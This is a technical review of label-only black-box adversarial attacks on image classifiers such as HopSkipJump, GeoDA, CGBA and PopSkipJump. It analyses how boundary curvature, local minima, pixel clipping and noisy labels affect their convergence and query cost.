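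Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compared 29 query-based attacks and ranked CISA, which also uses a surrogate, first among the label-only ones. Xu and colleagues have since added momentum to Prior-OPT. Their attack keeps a running sum of earlier gradient estimates and makes the next estimate at a point between that sum and the current search direction. A single estimate with 200 random vectors in 3,072 dimensions recovers about 4% of the true gradient on average, so they multiply each estimate by the inverse of this share, about 24, before adding it to the sum. They report better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks, including on a classifier based on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

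## What happens when the boundary curves?

For untargeted attacks, qFool and GeoDA assume that the boundary near the source image is almost flat, so that the normal at any boundary point there gives the direction from the image to the closest boundary point. On a curved boundary the normal changes from point to point, so a search along the normal at one point goes in a slightly wrong direction, even if the attacker knows that normal exactly.

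### Where the flatness assumption comes from

The assumption is older than these attacks. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) recounts that early researchers on adversarial examples suspected deep networks of having boundaries like those of linear classifiers. Rahmati and colleagues base GeoDA on the claim that boundaries have a low mean curvature near natural images, citing three papers by Alhussein Fawzi and co-authors published between 2016 and 2018. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard co-wrote all three papers as well as qFool and GeoDA, so this evidence and these two attacks come largely from the same researchers.

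A boundary can have low mean curvature without being flat. In d dimensions, its principal curvatures measure how much it bends in each of d − 1 perpendicular directions, and the mean curvature is their average. For a 224 by 224 colour image, there are 150,527 principal curvatures. If the boundary bent with a radius of 1 in ten directions and not at all in the others, the mean curvature would be only 0.00007. Bends towards and away from the source image also cancel in the average. According to Mickisch and colleagues, Fawzi and co-authors found that boundaries were flat in most directions and curved in very few.

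GeoDA's convergence theorem assumes that κr < 1, where κ is 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary. Because κ depends on the boundary's sharpest bend, a low mean curvature also doesn't guarantee that this condition holds.

### An adversarial region shaped like a ball

Suppose the adversarial region is a ball of radius R whose nearest point is at distance r from the source image. Let α be the angle at the ball's centre between the source image and the current boundary point, so that α is zero at the closest boundary point.

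The exact normal at the current boundary point leads straight to the centre of the ball. But qFool and GeoDA move in that direction from the source image, not from the boundary point, and their path makes an angle α with the line to the centre. It passes the centre at a distance of (r + R) sin α, so it misses the ball if

sin α > R/(r + R).

If it hits, the law of sines gives the new angle:

α_new = arcsin((r + R) sin α / R) − α.

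The new boundary point lies on the opposite side of the closest one. The table shows one search with an exact normal, starting from α = 20°.

| Ball radius | Perturbation before | New angle | Perturbation after | Search misses if α exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10r | 3.78r | 2° | 1.07r | 65° |
| 3r | 1.56r | 7° | 1.09r | 49° |
| 2r | 1.31r | 11° | 1.10r | 42° |
| r | 1.11r | 23° | 1.15r | 30° |
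| 0.5r | 1.04r | no hit | no hit | 19° |

For the largest ball, one search removes almost all of the excess. For R = r, the first search makes the perturbation slightly longer, and repeating the search lengthens it further. Over three searches, the angle grows from 20° to 23°, 29° and then 45°, and the perturbation grows from 1.11r to 1.48r. The fourth search misses the ball. In the last row, the first search misses even though the attacker starts only 4% above the minimum.

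A binary search that starts at the source image can only return points on the near side of the ball, where cos α is at least R/(r + R). For R = 10r, α is at most 25°, so the search along the normal can't miss the ball. It can miss only if R is below about 2.4r.

GeoDA's pseudocode has no step for handling a miss. It uses the smallest distance at which the label changes, which works only if such a distance exists. In an untargeted attack, the path may still reach some other wrong label further away, but a targeted attack would need it to reach one particular region.

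### What the condition κr < 1 does and does not ensure

Each search multiplies a small angle α by about r/R, or κr, so the angle shrinks only if κr is below 1, which is GeoDA's condition. On a ball with κr above 1, more iterations increase the error, although Rahmati and colleagues write that the effect of curvature "can be addressed only by increasing the number of iterations".

The condition isn't sufficient if the attacker starts far from the closest point. For example, when R = 2r, κr is only ½, but a search that starts at 45° misses the ball, even though 45° is on the near side.

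A real boundary curves differently in different directions, and near the closest point the search treats each direction separately. If the boundary bends away from the source image with curvature k in some direction, the search multiplies the boundary point's offset in that direction by −kr. So one direction with k above 1/r is enough to drive an exact search away from the minimum, even if the boundary is flat in the other 150,526 directions.

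### When the boundary encloses the source image

The boundary can also curve the other way, around the source image, which is the main case in GeoDA's convergence proof. If the correctly classified region is a ball of radius R, every straight line from the source image eventually leaves it, so the search always reaches the boundary. Each search also reduces the angle, unless the attacker starts at the farthest boundary point, directly opposite the closest one. With R = 2r and a start at 50°, three searches reduce the perturbation from 1.56r to 1.20r, then 1.06r, then 1.02r.

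At the closest boundary point, a boundary that curves around the source image can't have a radius of curvature smaller than r, because it would then come closer to the source image somewhere else. A boundary that bends away has no such limit. Curvature can therefore defeat an exact search near the minimum only when the adversarial region bulges towards the source image, as in the first example.

### Why a limited step copes better

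HopSkipJump can use the same exact normal without missing the adversarial ball. Take R = r = 1 and a boundary point at 50°, where a search from the source image along the normal fails. The perturbation size D is 1.56. A step of length D from the boundary point passes through the centre and ends 0.56 beyond it, still inside the ball. The search back towards the source image then finds a boundary point at distance 1.03. The next step has length D/√2, with D now 1.03, and reduces the perturbation to 1.001.

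For small angles, a step of length s followed by a return multiplies α by

(1 − s/R) / (1 + s/r).

The size of this factor is below 1 for every step shorter than 2R, the diameter of the ball. As s grows, the factor approaches −r/R, the result for a search along the normal, but HopSkipJump's halving rule prevents steps that long. With R = 0.5 and r = 1, for example, the first step from 50° has length 1.24 and leaves the ball. Halving the step once keeps it inside, and the return to the boundary then reduces the perturbation from 1.24 to 1.005.

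On a boundary that encloses the source image, the search along the normal is faster. With R = 2r, it multiplies a small angle by 0.5, while taking a step of length r and returning multiplies it by 0.75. With an exact normal, the better method therefore depends on which way the boundary bends, which the attacker doesn't know in advance.

### A noisy normal makes the mean curvature important

Noise in the estimated normal makes the search along it much more sensitive to the boundary's average bend. If the normal is estimated from 100 queries at the boundary point closest to an ImageNet image, the search path hits an adversarial ball only if R is at least about 4,700r. For the last estimate in GeoDA's 20,000-query schedule, with cosine accuracy c = 0.155, R must be at least about 80r. Both conditions are far stricter than κr < 1.

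A ball is a pessimistic example because it curves equally in every direction. The random error in the estimate is spread over all the directions along the boundary, so the path encounters roughly the average of their curvatures. If H is the mean curvature, counted as positive when the boundary bends away from the source image, the path reaches the boundary only if

H ≤ c² / (2r(1 − c²)).

This assumes that each curvature stays constant over the length of the search. For 100 queries, the limit on mean curvature is 0.0002/r. A boundary that has a radius of curvature r in ten directions and is flat in the others has a mean curvature of 0.00007/r, so a noisy search would still reach it. The assumption of low mean curvature is therefore relevant when the attacker's normal estimate is poor, but when the estimate is accurate, the few sharpest bends also matter.

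HopSkipJump must also take shorter steps when the adversarial region is a ball. If the ball has radius R, a step along an estimate with accuracy c stays inside only if it is shorter than 2Rc, which is 0.41r for R = 10r and 100 queries. Starting from 20°, the attack would have to halve its first step four times, from 3.78r to 0.24r. The halving takes only a few queries, but the shorter step makes less progress.

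### The criticism from CGBA

Reza and colleagues argue that a search along the normal fails in narrow adversarial regions because it explores only one line, unlike the semicircular search of their own attack, CGBA. To show that the problem remains with an exact normal, they analyse a boundary shaped like a parabola,

y = x²/(4p) + h,

with the source image at the origin and the adversarial region above the curve. The smallest perturbation is h. They start at the point where a straight line from the source image just touches the curve, which is the most oblique boundary point the attacker could find.

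If this line rises at 45 degrees, p equals h and the starting point is (2h, 2h), at distance 2.83h. The search along the exact normal ends at (−2h, 2h), which is equally far away. The next search leads back to the first point, so the attack alternates between the two and never gets closer. If the line is steeper than 45 degrees, the search doesn't find the boundary.

Here too, κr < 1 doesn't guarantee convergence. The parabola's smallest radius of curvature is 2p, so κr is ½ at 45 degrees and 0.71 at 50 degrees. The theorem implies convergence in both cases, but the search misses in both. At 45 degrees, a start slightly closer to the minimum would converge. At 50 degrees, the search misses from every start with x between 1.18h and 1.68h, the point where the line touches the curve.

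Reza and colleagues also compared the two searches on 1,000 ImageNet images, starting both from the same boundary point with the same estimated normal. The semicircular search gave smaller perturbations at every number of queries they tried. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, though, because a search along a noisy normal also does badly on a flat boundary.

Their drawings of the boundary are more direct evidence about curvature. For five images in untargeted attacks and five pairs in targeted ones, they used 400 queries to estimate the normal at the first boundary point, then traced the boundary in the plane containing the source image, the boundary point and the estimated normal. The boundary was nearly straight in the untargeted cases but strongly curved in the targeted ones, where the adversarial region was also narrow. They give no curvature values, so the drawings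 can't be compared with the limits above.

The planes also limit what the drawings show. On a flat boundary, 400 queries give an accuracy of at most 0.16, even if the attack samples from CGBA's usual subspace of 9,408 dimensions and that subspace contains the whole normal. The estimated normal is then at least 81 degrees off, so each drawing shows the boundary along a largely random direction. Such a drawing would usually look flat even if the boundary bent sharply in a few directions and was flat in the rest, so the untargeted drawings don't rule out sharp bends in other directions. The targeted drawings are more informative because they show a bend even though the direction wasn't chosen for its curvature.

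Distance may explain part of the contrast. The search depends on the curvature multiplied by the distance, so the same curvature matters more when the attacker is further away. Reza and colleagues similarly say that the boundary appears flatter from the source image as the attack gets closer. They also suggest that target regions are wider on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

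### Measurements of the curvature

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured principal curvatures directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They had full access to the networks, so they could compute the second derivatives that label-only attackers lack. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they looked for the direction in which the boundary was closest, then for the closest boundary in a perpendicular direction, and so on. The main text reports 50 points in the curvature analysis, while an appendix describes 50 images with ten directions each.

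The boundary's mean curvature was higher at points between a test image and an adversarial image than at points between two test images. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more in subspaces spanned by the adversarial directions than in random subspaces. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, made the boundary flatter.

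These results qualify the flatness assumption but don't refute it. The low curvature in random subspaces agrees with the earlier finding that the boundary is flat in most directions, which matters most for a noisy estimate. However, the boundary bends more in the directions where it is close, which are the directions an attack tries to find. Because the boundary also bends in opposite ways at every point, its average curvature can be low even when it curves considerably in some directions.

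The boundary's average direction of curvature is less favourable to qFool and GeoDA. On normally trained networks, the mean curvature near adversarial images tended to be negative. Paiton and colleagues describe negative curvature as a boundary "bowing outward", which leaves the direction unclear. But they also say that positive curvature at the closest boundary point requires a radius larger than the distance to the image. That limit applies only to a boundary that curves around the image, so negative curvature should mean that the adversarial region bulges towards the image. A search along the normal can miss a region with this shape.

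How often it would miss depends on the curvature κ multiplied by the distance r, but the paper reports the two separately. About half of the test images had an adversarial example within a distance of 0.1 on the normally trained network. On the adversarially trained network, that distance was between 0.5 and 1. The curvature would have to fall by a factor of five to ten just to keep κr the same, so a flatter boundary isn't necessarily easier to search.

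Paiton and colleagues also used different networks from those in most attack experiments. Their networks have a smooth activation function, the ELU, because their method needs second derivatives. Many image classifiers, including the standard ResNet-50, use the ReLU function, which makes the boundary a set of flat pieces joined at creases. Such a boundary can still bend considerably over the length of a search, but it does so at the creases.

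Corners between classes cause a similar problem. Paiton and colleagues measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes at a time, but the region of a target class usually borders several. Suppose this region is a wedge with two flat sides. The source image lies on the wedge's central plane, and the wedge's edge is the part of the region closest to it. If the wedge's opening angle is below 90 degrees, a search along the exact normal of either side misses the region from every starting point, even though the curvature is zero everywhere on both sides.

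This may help explain why the measurements differ from CGBA's drawings. A targeted attack usually starts on a line between two natural images, where Paiton and colleagues found the flatter boundaries, but CGBA's drawings of targeted attacks show narrow, strongly curved regions. Corners, longer distances and ImageNet's larger number of classes could all contribute, and neither study separates their effects.

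Paiton and colleagues also question the earlier evidence because they consider its curvature formulas incorrect. They tested two of these formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. The formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli gave errors of up to 150,000. As printed, it doesn't rescale the gradient to length 1 before using it to remove the component along the normal.

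The other formula, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, does rescale the gradient. Its average error on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions was 0.1, which is exactly what results if the formula gets all nine curvatures right and adds a tenth value of zero for the direction along the normal. The same explanation fits every sphere in the test. An extra zero among thousands of values would hardly change a mean curvature, so the earlier finding of mostly flat boundaries could still be right if Fawzi and co-authors rescaled the gradient. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that previous studies may have computed the correct curvature for the cases they examined.

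## Why can the search settle far from the smallest perturbation?

An attack can estimate the normal perfectly on a flat boundary and still stop at a perturbation three times the smallest one. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label only where x is between −1 and 3, so there is an adversarial region on each side. The source image is at the origin, and the closest adversarial image is at (−1, 0), at distance 1. An attacker who starts at (5, 4) and searches back towards the source image finds the boundary point (3, 2.4). The exact normal there is (1, 0), and a search along it from the source image ends at (3, 0), at distance 3. HopSkipJump also approaches (3, 0), by repeatedly stepping along the normal from the boundary and searching back towards the source image.

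The point (3, 0) is stationary because the direction to it from the source image is parallel to the normal, and it is a local minimum because every nearby boundary point is farther from the source image. The random perturbations are too short to reach the other region, so the search cannot detect it from the labels, and extra queries only give more evidence for a normal that was already right. Half of all starting directions lead to distance 3 and the other half to distance 1.

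Some stationary points are easier to leave than others. The far tips of the ellipse in the first section are local maxima, so any small error in the normal moves the boundary point off the tip, and later steps take it further away. At a local minimum, a small error makes the perturbation longer, but later steps bring the attack back to the same point.

In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) looked for local minima on real boundaries. They ran an attack twice on a network trained on MNIST, then traced the boundary in the plane through the two final directions. It had two local minima, and the starting region determined which one the attack reached. They also used Sign-OPT to attack one MNIST image from about 400 random starts. The final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, so the worst run was only 14% above the best, and some of that spread may come from runs that hadn't fully converged.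 On a classifier made of decision trees, the distances ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that different random seeds lead to different perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and infers that there are many local minima. This is weaker evidence because the attack changes randomly chosen pixel values one at a time, so it could end at different images even if the boundary were flat.

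### Starting from a picture of the target class

A targeted attack usually starts from a photograph unrelated to the source image. Chen and colleagues warn that HopSkipJump "may be trapped in a bad local minimum" when it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. They give this as one reason its targeted perturbations on ImageNet were large. The median was 10.95 after 20,000 queries, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, averaged 0.96.

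Local minima can't account for all of that gap, because HopSkipJump hadn't converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, its median targeted perturbation was 0.21 after 20,000 queries, while Carlini–Wagner's average was 0.33. A typical arbitrary start therefore worked well on small images, although the median doesn't show how large the perturbations were in the worst cases.

Liu and colleagues ran targeted qFool on 250 ImageNet images. It was well ahead of the Boundary Attack in the first several thousand queries, but the two curves met at 100,000. Both attacks used the same pairs of images, so a bad starting image can't by itself explain why qFool lost its lead. Another possible cause is its fixed step length, which eventually becomes too long for the remaining distance.

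They also attacked one picture of a school bus from nine starting images. The table gives the mean squared change per pixel value and lists the starting images of each class in the same order in both columns.

| Target class | Distance to the starting image | Distance after about 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| French loaf | 0.159, 0.180, 0.182 | 0.00053, 0.00079, 0.00058 |
| Golden retriever | 0.122, 0.192, 0.211 | 0.00031, 0.00071, 0.00031 |
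| Sunflower | 0.126, 0.155, 0.200 | 0.00071, 0.00089, 0.00036 |

A closer starting image didn't lead to a smaller perturbation. The nearest and farthest of the nine starting images, both golden retrievers, ended at almost the same distance, while the third retriever ended about 50% farther away in Euclidean distance. That pattern would fit two local minima, but with one run per image it could also reflect slow progress. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the network may process two images with similar pixels very differently.

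### Hard pairs of images

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, studied the cases where attacks do much worse than their median result. They call a pair of source and starting images a hard case if an attack can't get below a chosen distance within its query budget. On CIFAR-10 they allowed 50,000 queries and set the distance at 0.9, a lenient threshold given HopSkipJump's targeted median of 0.21. All three attacks they tested had hard cases, and some pairs of classes produced many more than others. In one example, with a car as the source image and a dog as the target, the attacks that estimate gradients made no progress even with 100,000 queries.

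A large final distance doesn't prove that the attack is in a local minimum, since the smallest perturbation may itself be large. Zheng and colleagues plotted the boundaries around images that were hard to attack and found that the boundaries were far from these images. Vo and colleagues found stronger evidence of local minima by changing only the starting image. When attacking an image of a car, the Boundary Attack found a smaller perturbation from one picture of a dog than from a second, whereas Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better from the second. So an attacker can't rank starting images once and use the ranking for every attack.

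To illustrate the problem, Vo and colleagues use a two-dimensional boundary,

z₂ = (z₁ − 2)(z₁ − 1)²(z₁ + 1)³,

with the target class above it. The curve has two dips, with their lowest points at about (0.10, −2.05) and (1.74, −2.93), and a peak at (1, 0) between them. For a source image well below the curve, both dips can contain a local minimum. An attack that has settled in one would have to move away from the source image, over the peak, to reach the other.

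Sign-OPT's gradient estimates become noisy near a local minimum because the gradient shrinks. Sign-OPT estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction, and at a minimum that change is zero. HopSkipJump doesn't have this problem in general because it estimates the normal to the boundary, which can be estimated from labels just as well at a local minimum as anywhere else.

### When pixel values reach their limits

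Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and Chen and colleagues clip every image to this range by default, which bends the search path when a pixel reaches its limit. For example, suppose a two-pixel image, (0.9, 0.5), is 0.3 away from a flat boundary with the normal (0.8, 0.6). The closest boundary point would be (1.14, 0.68), which isn't a valid image. A clipped search along the normal moves diagonally until the first pixel reaches 1, then changes only the second pixel and reaches the boundary at (1, 0.87), which is 0.38 from the original image.

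This is the closest valid adversarial image, so clipping does no harm here. The same is true in any number of dimensions if the boundary is flat and the normal is exact. But the direction from the source image to this image has a cosine of only 0.79 with the normal, so this image isn't a stationary point in the sense of HopSkipJump's convergence theorem, which doesn't account for the limits on pixel values.

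Clipping causes more trouble when the estimated normal is inaccurate. Suppose the estimate is (1, 0), with a cosine accuracy of 0.8. A search along it would meet the boundary at distance 0.375 without clipping, but clipping ends the path at (1, 0.5), which still has the correct label, so the search fails. Long searches are affected most. On a 224 by 224 colour image with r = 1, a search along a normal estimated from 100 queries has to cover a distance of about 49, which changes a typical pixel value by 0.13. Many dark and bright pixels would reach their limits before the search covered that distance.

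HopSkipJump does better with the inaccurate estimate. From the boundary point (0.9, 1), at distance 0.5, a clipped step along (1, 0) and a return reduce the distance to 0.40. However, the attack doesn't stay at the best valid image after reaching it. From there, a step of length D along the exact normal can raise only the second pixel, which stops at 1, and the return then reduces the changes to both pixels. The attack ends at distance 0.40 instead of 0.38. With the shorter steps of iteration 42, the distance increases by only about 2%.

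### Halving the step until nothing is left

If the estimated normal points towards the region with the correct label, HopSkipJump keeps halving its step until the step is too short to cross the gap left by the binary search. Suppose a 224 by 224 colour image has D = 10, the gap is the largest that the tolerance allows, and the estimate has a cosine of −0.02 with the true normal. A first step of length 10 then needs 21 halvings, and the accepted step is about 0.000005 long.

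The next binary search can't improve on this boundary point, because the remaining gap is already within its tolerance. The next iteration therefore starts from the same point under the same conditions, and the attack can waste several estimates in a row while appearing to have converged.

On a flat boundary without clipping, an estimate points the wrong way only if all the labels agree, which HopSkipJump's settings make very unlikely. The risk is greater in programs that use a longer sampling radius when the boundary curves. Clipping can also send a step back to the correct label even if the estimate points the right way. In the two-pixel example, the estimate (0.8, −0.6) has a positive cosine of 0.28 with the normal. But at (1, 0.87) the first pixel can't rise any further, so the clipped step only lowers the second pixel and leads back to the correct label, however many times the step is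 halved.

### Choosing a better start

Before CGBA begins, Reza and colleagues choose among several images of the target class. They use the one-query test described earlier to skip any direction that doesn't improve on the shortest distance found so far. With one image, finding the first boundary point took about 20 queries, and the point was at a distance of about 85. Using 50 images reduced that distance by more than 30 and took about 110 extra queries.

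That number of queries is plausible. In a random sequence of 50 images, an average of 3.5 of the last 49 are better than every image before them. Testing the 49 images takes one query each, and the binary search for each improvement takes 20, for an average total of 119 queries. Starting from a single image, CGBA-H, the version of CGBA for targeted attacks, needed about 1,000 queries to reach a median perturbation of 56.

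The experiment shows that a closer boundary point speeds up the attack, but not that it leads to a better local minimum. In the example with two flat boundaries, one start might give the boundary point (3, 0.5) and another (−1, 4). The first is at distance 3.04 and the second at 4.12, so the attacker would choose the first and end at distance 3, even though the second would have led to distance 1.

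Xiao and colleagues delay choosing a single starting direction. Their method, BOSH, runs an existing attack for a while from each direction in a random pool, then replaces the worst directions with new ones similar to the best 20% found so far. The table compares BOSH with plain restarts of Sign-OPT on 100 MNIST images.

| Method | Starts | Queries per image | Mean perturbation | Images with a perturbation below 1.0 |
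|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1 | 25,456 | 1.07 | 49% |
| Sign-OPT | 30 | 771,283 | 0.98 | 57% |
| Sign-OPT | 100 | 2,567,382 | 0.91 | 65% |
| BOSH with Sign-OPT | 30 | 252,014 | 0.91 | 67% |

At a budget of 1.0, the network looks robust on 51% of these images to an evaluator who uses a single start (first row), but on only 33% with BOSH (last row). BOSH needs ten times as many queries as a single run, which may be acceptable for someone testing their own model but not for an attacker who pays for each query.

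RamBoAttack changes how the attack moves rather than where it starts, combining gradient estimation with a search that alters one small block of the image at a time. The blocks are roughly the size of the patterns that the network's filters detect. Small moves along the boundary can't improve on a stationary point, but changing a whole block can be a large move. Vo and colleagues report that their attack depends much less on the starting image.

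*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* argues that most attacks still neglect the choice of starting direction. *GuidedRay*, from September 2026, focuses on this choice for targeted attacks under the maximum norm. It changes every pixel value by the same amount and takes the signs of the changes from a picture of the target class. This discards the sizes of the differences between the original image and that picture, so the path may never reach the target class. GuidedRay therefore varies the picture with noise, rotation, cropping or colour changes and uses one query to test whether each new direction reaches the target class. Once one does, it flips the signs in blocks and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer.

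The variety of the pictures matters more than the quality of any single one. In a test on CIFAR-10, about 38% of directions worked in sets of very similar directions and 40% in varied sets. But similar directions tend to fail together, so only 73% of the sets of 200 similar directions contained at least one that worked, compared with 98% of the varied sets.

With 5,000 queries and one picture of the target class, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a maximum change of 0.03, while HopSkipJump succeeded on 51.8%. On ImageNet, at a much looser limit of 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% and HopSkipJump on 35.5%. Thirty pictures raised GuidedRay's ImageNet rate to 77.4%, but HopSkipJump was not tested with a choice of thirty starts.

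Most of GuidedRay's failures on ImageNet seem to happen before the search for a smaller perturbation begins. With one target picture, it found a working direction for only 42.0% of images within 10,000 queries, barely more than the share on which the whole attack succeeded. But the paper also reports that 47.2% of directions taken straight from a target picture pass the one-query test, which casts doubt on the 42.0% figure, since thousands of varied attempts should succeed more often than a single one.

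### Telling a local minimum from an inaccurate normal

To tell whether noise or a local minimum has stalled an attack, an evaluator can stay at the same boundary point and estimate the normal from many more queries. If noise caused the stall, the better estimate and a suitably short step will shrink the perturbation. For example, if HopSkipJump has stalled at 2r on a flat boundary with a 224 by 224 colour image, an estimate from 10,000 queries and the best step would reduce the distance by about 4%, which a binary search can easily measure. At a local minimum, even the exact normal gives no improvement.

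Another check, which takes less work, compares the estimated normal with the direction from the source image. On a flat boundary, an estimate from 1,000 queries has a cosine of about 0.065 with the true normal. At a local minimum, the direction from the source image is the true normal, so its cosine with the estimate should also be about 0.065. At 2r, the expected cosine is half as large, 0.032, and the random error is only about 0.002. Uneven labels lower both values, and clipping can lower the cosine even at the best valid image. An evaluator with access to the network can compute the true normal and use it in place of the estimate.

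Neither check shows whether a smaller minimum exists elsewhere, so the evaluator also has to restart from other images. If another start gives a clearly smaller perturbation, the first result wasn't the minimum, but agreement between restarts is harder to interpret. On a flat boundary, for example, GeoDA ends at about the same distance from any start, because only its last estimate matters. Restarts are therefore most informative after the evaluator has ruled out a noisy normal. If one start in ten leads to the smallest perturbation, the evaluator needs 29 independent starts for a 95% chance of including one that does.

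## What happens when labels are noisy or pixels are rounded?

The calculations so far assume that the classifier always gives the same image the same label and receives the exact pixel values the attacker sends. Some classifiers add randomness as a defence, so the same image can get different labels. Ordinary image files round each pixel value to one of 256 brightness levels. Random labels mainly cause errors in the binary search, while rounding mainly causes errors in the estimate of the normal.

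### A wrong label in a search and in an average

Suppose 5% of the answers about whether an image is adversarial are wrong. HopSkipJump's binary search on a 224 by 224 colour image takes 26 queries, so the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%.

After a wrong label, the search keeps the half of the segment that doesn't contain the boundary. All the remaining midpoints then lie on the same side of the boundary, so if the later labels are correct, the search converges to the mislabeled midpoint. If the error comes in the first step, the search ends on average a quarter of the segment away from the boundary. The point it returns may not be adversarial. If it isn't, the attack recovers only if its step along the estimated normal crosses into the adversarial region, because the next search covers only the segment up to its starting point.

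Late errors are also harmful because HopSkipJump's sampling radius is so small. If the segment is perpendicular to the boundary, an error in step 20 leaves an average gap of only half a millionth of the segment. But that gap is still about 28 times a typical perturbation's component along the normal (h ≈ 28), so practically no perturbation crosses the boundary. The random errors also hide the problem. With 100 queries, the labels would all agree only 0.6% of the time, so a check for unanimous labels would rarely detect it.

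An average over many perturbations tolerates wrong labels much better. Each wrong label flips the sign of one perturbation, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, the average's component along the normal shrinks by 10%. The attacker can make up for this with 23% more queries.

Repeating each query and taking the majority answer therefore makes sense for the search but not for the estimate. Three repeats reduce the chance of an error during the search from 74% to 17%, and five reduce it to 3%, using 130 queries in total. For the estimate, querying 100 perturbations three times each gives a cosine accuracy of 0.020 on a flat boundary. Querying 300 different perturbations once each gives 0.032, even though some of the labels are wrong.

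### HopSkipJump on region-based classification

Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested HopSkipJump on region-based classification, a defence that classifies random points in a small cube around the input and returns the most common label. The returned label is stable far from the boundary, where almost all the points get the same label, but near the boundary the same image can get different labels in different queries.

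The attack's convergence became unstable because the binary search had trouble locating the boundary. Chen and colleagues solved this by raising the search tolerance to 0.01. The usual tolerance for the MNIST digits in this test is 0.000046, so the search now stopped after 7 queries instead of 15, before reaching the part of the segment where the labels were least reliable. They mention only the tolerance, but the sampling radius must have grown too if the estimate was to work well, because h could have reached 220 with the usual radius of D/d.

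With 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump found adversarial images within a Euclidean distance of 3.0 for 93% of the digits, and with no pixel changed by more than 0.3 for 82%. The Euclidean limit is lenient, since the attack's median distance on an undefended network was 1.67 after 5,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump did about as well as BPDA, a white-box attack designed for this kind of defence. It converged only slightly more slowly than on ordinary networks.

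### PopSkipJump's model of the noise

A coarser search works when only the labels near the boundary are unreliable. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers that can return a wrong label at any distance from the boundary. It assumes that repeated queries of the same image give independent answers, and it defines the boundary as the place where the original label and its rival are equally likely.

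Let x be the position on the search segment, from 0 at the adversarial end to 1 at the source image. PopSkipJump assumes that the classifier returns the original label with probability

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−4s(x − z))).

Here z is the position of the boundary, ε is the error rate far from the boundary, and s sets how abruptly the probability changes. If s = 10 and ε = 0, the probability rises from 12% to 88% over a tenth of the segment. If s is infinite, the model is an ordinary classifier whose answers are wrong at a fixed rate ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the probabilities for images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found they had roughly this shape.

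### A search that can recover from errors

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a search that keeps a probability for every combination of z, s and ε on a grid:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all combinations.
2. Query the point whose answer should reveal the most about the three values.
3. Update the probabilities using Bayes' rule, and repeat.
4. After every ten queries, calculate how many queries the next estimate of the normal would need. Stop when ten more search queries change that number by ten or less.

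If the attacker assigns a probability to each half of the segment instead of discarding one, a wrong answer doesn't rule out the correct half. Suppose 5% of answers are known to be wrong. A first answer of "adversarial" at the midpoint then gives a 95% probability that the boundary lies on the source image's side. The other half keeps 5%, which later answers can raise. Each answer carries about 0.71 bits of information instead of 1, so an ideal search needs about 36 queries to match the precision of 26 error-free ones, compared with 130 if each query is repeated five times.

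The attack also drops HopSkipJump's halving rule, because testing a single image reliably can take many queries. Instead, it makes the next search segment 50% longer, so the segment is more likely to contain the boundary.

### How many queries a noisy estimate needs

PopSkipJump calculates the accuracy C that HopSkipJump would expect without noise, then uses enough queries to match it. The required number is

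n ≈ C²(d − 1) / (α²(1 − C²)),

where α measures how strongly the labels depend on the perturbation's component along the normal. For an exact boundary point and no noise, α is √(2/π), and the rule agrees with the accuracy formula derived earlier for a flat boundary. Random errors multiply α by 1 − 2ε, and a gap multiplies it by e^(−h²/2). (Equation 6 of the paper multiplies the gap by the noise's standard deviation where it should divide by it, as the paper's own proof shows.)

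A gradual change in probability increases the number of queries needed much more than occasional errors do. If β is the typical size of a perturbation's component along the normal, as a fraction of the segment, α is about 2sβ when the perturbations are short compared with the transition. Halving the radius then quadruples the number of queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider s = 1 typical of deep networks. At that value, HopSkipJump's radius for an MNIST digit would increase the number of queries from 100 to about 7.7 billion.

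PopSkipJump therefore uses a radius of √d × D/100, which is 0.28D for MNIST and 220 times HopSkipJump's. In the same example, it needs about 160,000 queries. Before choosing this radius, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on ordinary networks with radii from D/d to D and found that its final perturbations hardly changed. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that the estimated normal is less accurate at long radii, because HopSkipJump can make progress with any positive accuracy. The rule would need changing for larger images, since the radius for a 224 by 224 colour image would be almost four times the distance to the source image.

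### What the MNIST test found

In their simplest test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced 5% or 10% of a network's labels with other labels chosen at random. The table gives median perturbation sizes for 500 MNIST digits, with the median number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | No noise | 5% of labels replaced | 10% of labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 0.60 (14,270) | 0.63 (17,856) | 0.65 (17,931) |
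| HopSkipJump | 0.61 (12,844) | 2.16 (13,333) | 3.67 (13,108) |
| HopSkipJump, each query three times | 0.59 (38,532) | 0.75 (42,009) | 1.32 (40,813) |
| Boundary Attack | 0.46 (27,560) | 15.58 (27,561) | 15.84 (27,551) |
| Boundary Attack, each query three times | 0.49 (82,665) | 15.60 (82,716) | 15.90 (82,677) |

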